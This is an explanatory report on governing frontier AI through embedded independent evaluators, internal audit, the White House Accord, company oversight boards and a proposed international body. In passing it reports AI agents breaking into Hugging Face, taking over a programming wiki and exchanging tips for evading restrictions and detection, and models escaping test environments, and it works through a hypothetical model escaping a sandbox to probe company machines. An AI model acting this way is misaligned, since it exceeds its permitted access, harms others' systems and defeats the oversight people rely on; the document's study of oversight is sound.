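# Independent watchdogs inside AI companies and a global body for AI regulation that includes rival states

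## What are these proposals, and what problem do they address?

Independent watchdogs inside AI companies and a global body for AI regulation are two proposals for governing the most advanced AI. Under the first, people inside the companies would check safety without answering to those who build and sell the product. The second would create an international organisation through which states, including rivals such as the United States and China, would coordinate their rules. The proposals address different problems, and the case for making them together depends on how those problems are connected.

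The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. A model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. By 2026, models also worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. People worry that these systems will help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, where a system does damage that nobody asked for. This risk became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

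### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can test a released model by using it, but they cannot test a version still in training, read the results of the company's own tests, or look through its record of things that went wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed that even the specialists companies invite in before a release often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

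Incident records are probably the hardest information for outsiders to get. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers discovered OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode before the Hugging Face break-in. Rogue agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. That episode left traces on a public website, but an incident confined to a company's own network would leave none that outsiders could find.

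Employees know more but may not be free to talk. In 2024, The Hill reported on a letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers called themselves some of the few people able to hold the companies to account, and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies.

The US government can examine AI models more closely than the public can. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A wider, voluntary framework for federal review followed in August, but the administration kept the text private, as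 Nolan (2026) described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. While the framework remains confidential, outsiders cannot judge the models or how the government reviews them.

### Two problems of incentive

Secrecy would matter less if the companies had every reason to be careful. Suppose a developer's safety team asks for two more months to test a model that is otherwise ready. The company bears the whole cost of waiting, since customers go to rivals and investors notice the delay. If the tests prevent an accident, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Even if everyone involved is honest, a developer that checks itself therefore has a reason to test less than everyone else would want and to interpret doubtful results favorably.

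The heads of these companies say much the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also believes that companies can be pushed the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new recruits who had joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few did, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice.

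That mechanism seems real, but it works on practices that a recruit can see from outside. It can do little about a test a company skipped or an incident it never recorded. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) is blunter about the limits of good intentions, noting that Amodei's concern had not been enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

States also have an incentive problem, because a government that restrains its companies fears losing ground to a rival that does not. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this rivalry official policy, describing a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. As recently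 as January 2026, Amodei held that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*.

How bad this problem is depends on what the states want. If each would rather race no matter what the other does, because it values a lead more than shared safety, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing what the other side is doing then changes nothing unless some penalty or reward comes with it. If each would hold back provided the other did too, the main obstacle is doubt about whether the other will, and good information could remove much of that doubt.

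Some writers suspect that the situation is closer to the hopeful case than talk of a race implies. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what makes coordination difficult when four of the people apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asked which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. If a few months' advantage on one kind of model has little military value, a government gives up less by waiting. Neither argument shows that Washington or Beijing ranks the outcomes this way, and the wording of the Action Plan suggests otherwise.

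### Why the two proposals need each other

If Congress put a flawless watchdog inside every American developer, the watchdogs would counteract the companies' incentive to rush. But Chinese developers would carry on as before, and Washington would still fear them. That fear might even grow, because an effective watchdog would sometimes delay a release. Political pressure to weaken the watchdogs would follow.

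The Toda Peace Institute, responding to Amodei, argued that governance of risks on this scale must extend beyond one coalition of democracies. It wants a body with legitimacy beyond that coalition to have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

An international agreement would be hard to verify without watchdogs inside the companies. Suppose two governments agree that none of their developers will train a model beyond a certain level of ability until it has passed certain tests. Whether they keep the agreement depends on whether staff ran the tests, what the results were, and whether anyone overruled them. A foreign government may be able to spot a large data centre from above, but it can't see a skipped test. Someone inside the company has to be in a position to notice and free to report it. The report must also convince people abroad. Staff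 from an American nonprofit working at Anthropic would not by themselves reassure the Chinese government, and the US government would want something equivalent inside Chinese developers.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan Amodei published on 12 September 2026 is one clear statement of the combined proposal. It aims to "pace" the frontier, by which he means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He argued that even an extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

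The steps, which need not come strictly in order, are these:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, Amodei wrote, and will need government support.
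3. Democratic governments, the United States among them, try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, without playing down how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

Only the first step came with a commitment, and it bound only Anthropic. Amodei asked every other developer to take the same step and called on governments to make such access compulsory. He asked competitors and governments to take the second step together, and governments alone to take the third. He called the first step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, which links company watchdogs to international promises. For the third, he suggested starting with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

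By November he had made the third step more specific, naming China and pairing coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls", the US limits on selling advanced AI chips there. Meanwhile, on 29 September, six AI firms had taken a step similar to the first by signing a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", the US government's new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

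The three steps ask governments to coordinate but do not propose an organisation to do it. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in June 2026 that there should ultimately be an international organisation able to help the world slow frontier development when needed, because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In October, more than 400 scientists called for an international body to standardise how developers contain their models during testing and to track containment failures, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

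### The experts' call of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on how the first step should work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter, titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Nobel physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. All signed in a personal capacity.

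They want every frontier developer to embed independent evaluators, who would examine its AI systems, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and the company's training, deployment, oversight, operational and safeguard practices. They set five minimum conditions:

- Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
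- Each developer embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can speak to the board promptly and without a filter, and can publish, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, whether by lawsuit or by cutting off money.
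- Evaluators get the access of a highly privileged employee, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

One signatory, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks.

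The list sets demanding requirements for access and candour, but it gives evaluators no power to stop anything. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can only tell the board and the public. The signatories described embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, not a replacement for it. They did not ask for a global body.

Their own position has also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the close ties that many of the forum's twelve member organisations have to the AI industry and to charities of the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that could supply the evaluators. This is a reason to scrutinise who is appointed, but it does not make the five conditions less sound.

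### Five kinds of overseer

AI overseers differ a great deal in power, though news coverage tends to call them all watchdogs or auditors. An internal watchdog is a person, team or committee within the developer. An embedded evaluator also works there but has an outside employer. An external auditor periodically checks the company against a stated standard and gives an opinion. A regulator acts for a government. A global body acts for many governments, and the usual models are the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) summarises an article in which Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor, proposed both as models. The aviation agency sets safety standards, audits compliance and analyses incidents, while the atomic agency coordinates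 standards for nuclear safety and security.

| Overseer | Who employs it | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal watchdog | The developer | Potentially everything, but management may control the flow | Whatever the company's own rules let it stop |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation | Roughly what a senior risk employee sees, on terms agreed with the developer | Nothing directly; it can warn the board and publish |
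| External auditor | An outside firm, usually one the developer hires | Records and systems within an agreed scope, for a limited time | Nothing directly; it can withhold a favourable opinion |
| Regulator | A government | What the law requires, or what the developer volunteers | A release or a practice, where a law gives it that power |
| Global body | An international organisation that states fund | What states report or allow it to inspect | Usually nothing inside a company; it depends on states to act |

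Most of the argument is about the last column. Some developers have written stopping rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight whose policies include conditions for halting development. But a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic can publicize its findings and take them to the board, and whether that is enough depends on how the company responds to bad news.

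## What makes a watchdog inside a company independent?

Companies call their safety teams independent for different reasons. A team may have its own director and a strict charter but still have to ask the head of product for its budget. The claim is easier to judge if independence is split into parts that someone could check in a contract, a charter or a payslip.

### The parts of independence

A watchdog's independence depends partly on who appoints it and who can remove it. If a chief executive hires the head of safety testing and can dismiss her at will, she will think about his reaction before she writes anything down, even if he never threatens her. A rule that only the board can remove her, and must record its reasons, reduces that pressure but doesn't eliminate it, because directors often defer to the chief executive.

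A watchdog's independence depends partly on its budget and on how its testers are paid. A watchdog with four staff can't properly test a model that four hundred people built, so whoever sets its budget also limits how much it can find. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a tester who delays a big release may reduce her own wealth. A company can stop tying testers' bonuses to on-time releases, but the conflict of interest created by shares is harder to remove.

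A watchdog's independence depends partly on what it may see. It can learn far more from raw test results, training logs and incident records than from a summary by the people it is checking. It also needs enough computing power to run its own tests, since otherwise it can only comment on other people's.

A watchdog's independence depends partly on who it reports to. If it reports to the head of research, the first person to hear about problems with the research is the one with the strongest motive to doubt them. Non-executive directors are more likely to take its reports seriously, provided management doesn't edit them first.

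A watchdog may be able to veto a release or put it on hold until the board decides, but most often it can only advise.

The last two parts concern what happens when the company ignores the advice. One is whether the watchdog can go to a regulator or the public. Signatories of the 2024 employees' letter complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing this. The other is whether the watchdog's staff are protected from retaliation if they speak. Dismissal is the easiest form to notice, but a manager can also freeze someone's pay, give her dull assignments or stop inviting her to meetings, all of which are harder to prove as retaliation.

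A company can't make up for a missing part of a watchdog's independence by strengthening another. For example, a veto does little if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it, and full access is of limited use if the watchdog has nobody to report its findings to.

Internal auditors long ago worked out much of what makes a watchdog independent. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, the board should approve the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, along with the audit budget. The chief auditor reports to the board on the substance of the work, even if an executive handles office administration. This leaves auditors free to tell the board the truth, but they have no veto and normally keep their findings inside the company, so it is the board that has to act.

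In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, and two colleagues, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, discussed panels that advise a developer or make decisions on risky work. They identified five choices for a board's designers: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Their list overlaps with the parts above but starts with what the board is for. That is sensible, because a panel set up to review research ethics could be independent and still have no say over a launch.

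The three were cautious about how far their advice goes. They described options and their likely effects, and cited the failures of several earlier boards as evidence that the job is hard.

### The three lines model

Large companies often divide this work according to the three lines model, which is common in banking. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Schuett worked out how an AI developer could use it. The division goes like this:

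1. The teams that build and ship the model manage the risks their work creates. If a research lead decides to train a more capable model, finding out what it can do is part of the same job.
2. A separate risk team helps the builders and challenges them. It sets testing methods and thresholds, and looks across the whole company for dangers that nobody has taken on. It still answers to management.
3. Internal audit checks the builders and the risk team, and reports to the board. It doesn't run the safety programme. It asks whether the tests measure what they should, and whether anyone acted on the results.

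The board sits above all three. Outside auditors and regulators stand apart from the structure and can check it.

Suppose a developer worries that thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The researchers assume the security staff have tested for this. The security staff protect the office network and assume the researchers are responsible for the research cluster. Each group is doing its job, but nobody is guarding the weights. A risk team with a view of the whole company might notice the gap. If it doesn't, internal audit might find it when it asks each group to show who is responsible.

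Schuett thought the model could close gaps like these, make existing risk practices more effective, and help directors oversee management. Directors see little of the daily work, and without internal audit almost everything they know about it comes from the executives they are meant to supervise.

He acknowledged that evidence for the model's effectiveness is limited. Banks are a discouraging example, since many had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto reviewed the model's weaknesses in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (2015), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute. The people taking risks had incentives to take more. Risk teams often lacked independence from the business, or the skill to challenge it, and internal audit could misjudge where the risks were. Arndorfer and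 Minto proposed treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line, in close contact with internal audit.

Schuett focused on the case for the audit team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow ordinary best practices in risk governance. An audit team could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take complaints from worried employees. Taking complaints may be one of its more valuable roles, because employees can go to the team without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

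Schuett has substantial reservations about internal audit. It adds friction, which slows a company that is trying to move fast. Senior management can capture it, and its quality depends on whether its staff can recognise bad practices. This last problem is probably worse in AI than in banking, because a bank's auditors can draw on decades of loan defaults, while an AI developer's auditors may have to judge a test invented last month. Schuett still concluded that developers should set up internal audit as an obvious first step, even though it might not be enough.

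### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised something that looks much like this model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page of text plus a page of signatures, Donald Trump's among them. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories committed their companies to four layers of "controls and audits":

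- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
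- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the inside and outside auditors. It also has to see that problems get fixed.

Hacking was mentioned because three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents, noted by Mascellino, in which models got out of their test environments or into other people's systems.

The Accord's design is a respectable sketch of an organisation. It includes a route to the board, which many corporate safety teams lack, and it specifies the outside check that Arndorfer and Minto wanted for banks. But in the three lines model, internal audit stays out of repairs so that it can judge them afterwards, whereas the Accord's internal team has to check the controls and also ensure that the company fixes what is wrong. If the team directs a repair itself, it will later be assessing its own work.

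The larger trouble is how much the page leaves to the companies.

| Part of independence | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | No rule for the internal team; each company picks its own outside auditor |
| Budget and pay | Nothing |
| Access | A duty to check all the controls, but no stated right to raw results or records |
| Reporting line | Reports go to an independent board committee |
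| Power to delay a release | None stated |
| Speaking to regulators or the public | Nothing |
| Protection from retaliation | Nothing |

The accord also has no penalties and no timeline, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. It doesn't give the auditor a standard to apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards as models improve, so for now an auditor could give a favourable opinion against whatever standard the client prefers. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made this his main objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that AI companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends.

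They also did much to shape the wording. The idea came from a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, according to Stan's summary of reports by Semafor and Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials helped shape the text. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch where the others agreed the Accord, but neither company signed.

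Those who did sign the deal described its force differently. Trump called it "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quoted him calling it "almost like a constitution". He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the deal "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, who didn't sign, sounded more satisfied. Basu reported that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

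The comparison with a constitution overstates the document's power. A constitution sets up courts and offices that can compel people to act, but this document sets up nothing outside the companies themselves. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. Such a public promise has a little value because journalists and employees can hold a company to it, and US consumer protection law sometimes applies to firms that deceive the public about their practices. But anyone bringing such a case would first have to show that the company had broken its promise, which would be hard because the promise is so loosely worded.

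### A finding a week before launch

Suppose a tester runs a new model forty times in a sealed test environment a week before launch, when the marketing department has already written the announcement. In three runs, the model finds a flaw in the environment, gets out and starts probing other machines on the company's network.

In a company with internal controls and nothing else, the finding could disappear at any of these points:

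1. The tester keeps quiet. She could blame a badly configured environment, which does happen, and she owns shares.
2. Her manager asks for more runs. This is a reasonable request, but the new batch takes eight days.
3. The research lead decides that the result falls below the company's threshold. If the threshold is that a model "reliably" escapes, three runs in forty leave plenty of room for argument.
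4. Engineers patch the flaw and repeat the test. The model no longer gets out that way, so they close the ticket, although its ability to find flaws hasn't changed at all.
5. Someone boils the whole episode down to a line for the launch meeting, such as "test environment issue found and resolved". The executive who approves the release never learns that there was a dangerous capability.

Each person in this story has an innocent reason for what they do, and none of them has to lie. They all answer, directly or through one other person, to someone who wants the launch.

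If the company had all four of the Accord's layers, the finding would still have to get past the tester, her manager and the research lead, because the internal controls are the same. The internal team could then catch it, but only by reading the raw results, because the launch summary would show the issue as resolved.

Even with the raw results, the team could go wrong by taking its job too literally. Its job is to check that controls work as intended, and a test designed to catch escapes did catch one. The team's duty to see that problems get fixed gives it a better reason to intervene. But it would then have to insist that patching the test environment didn't fix the model, and argue that technical point with the people who built the model during launch week.

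The outside auditor probably isn't in the building. An auditor who visits twice a year might find the three runs months later, if the agreed scope includes test logs and the sample happens to contain the right ones. The auditor's report goes to the company, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish it.

That leaves the board committee, the only body inside the company that doesn't report to the chief executive. Board committees often meet quarterly, so unless the internal team can call a meeting at once, the directors will learn of the escape after the model has been released to customers. If they do meet in time, an executive may present the matter without the tester in the room. The committee has a duty to see that the problem gets fixed, but no stated power to hold the release while that happens. A determined committee could probably persuade the full board to order a delay, but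 it would be hard to do so in a week with only three runs as evidence.

The extra layers help, but how much depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the committee would each catch half of the findings that the builders let through. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one such finding in eight gets past all three. If all three rely on the same summary from the product team, they will tend to miss the same things, and the figure could be close to one in two, which is what a single checker would miss.

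Two rules would close most of the gaps in this example. One would let the tester send her raw results straight to the committee's chair. The other would hold the launch until the committee replied in writing. The default outcome is very important when there is a deadline, and under the Accord the launch goes ahead if nobody answers in time.

Getting executives to act on warnings may be harder than detecting problems. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives, who had the power to act, had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

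### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aviation has tried a stronger internal watchdog than any in the Accord. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that an aircraft design is safe, delegates much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. They had legal authority to do the regulator's work and could refuse to find that a part met the rules. But Boeing paid them, and under an arrangement that began in 2009, it also chose and managed them, with the FAA supervising.

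Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single faulty sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its majority staff published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

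The investigators had obtained an internal survey that Boeing ran in 2016, while it was developing the aircraft. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how many people gave in. Both figures are still high for staff whose purpose was to withstand pressure. The second is more worrying, because the system relied on those people to speak up.

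The committee also traced what happened to particular warnings. In 2015 one authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, a problem much like the one behind the later accidents. The committee found several cases in which representatives either failed to pass important information to the FAA or raised a concern inside Boeing that went no further. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or investigated them poorly. Much the same happened to the tester's finding, even though the representatives at Boeing had a regulator they could call.

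By the measures above, Boeing's representatives had good access and formal power over approval, but did badly on appointment, pay and protection from retaliation. Their experience suggests that formal authority doesn't make up for dependence on the employer. The Accord's internal teams would be just as dependent on their employers and have less authority.

The comparison with Boeing has limits. Most of the aircraft that Boeing's employees helped to certify have flown safely, and delegation was only one of many causes of the crashes. The regulator wasn't fully independent of Boeing either. The House report described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

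### The cost of distance

The same accidents give a strong reason to hesitate before moving the watchdog outside the company. The FAA was well removed from Boeing's engineers. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software, and been too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

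The FAA could not easily have done the certification work itself, because most people who know a design well enough to certify it work for the firm that designed it. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that ending delegation to manufacturers would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

AI developers could make the same argument, and they would be partly right. Finding out what a model can do takes skill. A tester who has worked with a model for months knows which prompts bring out its abilities and which odd results come from a broken test. An outsider with a fixed list of questions may pass a model that an insider would have flagged. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so an expert watchdog that moves out of the company may be asking the wrong questions within months.

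But a watchdog's need for knowledge justifies only some kinds of closeness. It needs to sit near the engineers, read their logs and run their tools. It doesn't need the engineers to set its pay or the head of product to have the power to dismiss it. The Institute of Internal Auditors makes a similar distinction in its 2020 version of the three lines model, noting that "independence does not imply isolation". A developer could have its testers work beside the model team every day while the board committee controlled the testers' pay, promotion and removal. Embedded evaluators are a more thorough attempt to separate access from control.

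Social and career ties can still make a tester less independent. People who eat lunch together come to share assumptions, and a tester who has watched a team work hard on a model for a year will want it to do well. Few people have the skills for this work, so a tester may also expect to apply to the model team for her next job. Rotating staff would weaken these ties, but the watchdog would lose some of the knowledge that justified having testers work closely with the team.

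Boeing's later history shows that pay can remain a problem even after reform. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve manufacturers' in-house certifiers individually and banned supervisors from interfering with them. Boeing then reorganised how it managed its certifiers. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation than before, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

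## How have AI companies' own oversight bodies performed?

AI companies began setting up their own oversight bodies more than a decade ago. These bodies differ widely in power and purpose, but most have faced a test of whether they could change what the company did.

### Google's two ethics boards

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, and DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) that DeepMind built.

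The board did almost nothing. Google and DeepMind refused to name its members. The journalist Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes one meeting, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Google then let the board lapse, and Musk helped found a competitor, OpenAI, later that year. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure with its own independent board. Google ended those talks in 2021, and Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that a council of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

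The board also had nothing to control until one of the companies declared that DeepMind had built general intelligence, and neither company was required to declare it.

Google's second attempt was public and much weaker. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who could only advise. They were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of Google's AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

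Google dissolved the council before it gave any advice, so the case offers little evidence about whether advice works. It does show how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only because the company announced it. Employees had no formal power over the council, but they influenced Google more in nine days than the council did.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI's board had legal authority that Google's council lacked. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors.

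On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

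The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that the dismissal hadn't arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The usual account, that a safety board tried to stop a reckless company and lost to financial interests, is therefore only partly right. The old directors had acted within their authority, but without a full inquiry and without warning the people whose support they needed. They might have held out longer if they had explained their decision on the first day.

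The episode is better evidence that the directors, though they could remove Altman as chief executive, relied on him for much of what they knew. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three new features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had also confronted Toner over a safety paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised the company.

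### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when the company described it as an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control of it. Attorneys general police charities, so those of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block the plan, and they used that leverage to set conditions:

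- The committee stays with the nonprofit. It may oversee and review OpenAI's development of the technology, and it can stop the release of a product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General (2025) secured this in a signed memorandum.
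- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this condition.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original proposal, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charity's mission. But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

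Weissman had a point about the boards, because at the time of the restructuring every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people voting would have been deciding whether to keep their own seats. The one-year condition reduces this overlap but does not end it.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had dealt with a risk. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee often delays launches or approves everything.

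### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to influence the company through its board elections. Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, gave the trust a special class of shares whose main right is to elect directors, at first one and eventually a majority. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In 2024 the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs a software company. It elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. The trust's choices became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it elected Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

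This solves a problem that neither Google board could, because the people who choose the directors don't work for the chief executive and won't get richer if a model ships early. But the trustees can't hold a release or order a test. If they dislike a decision, they can complain or elect different directors. The trust would help a tester with an alarming result only if it had already elected directors who would listen to her.

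Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust also included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI companies' safety commitments, complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not published how large the majority must be. If a few big investors could form that majority between them, they could end the trust whenever they wanted.

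In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on developing more dangerous models and dropped a promise not to train them unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. This was a possible test of the trust, because under the earlier policy such changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. The trustees could have objected, but they may have agreed with the change, since Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone would achieve little.

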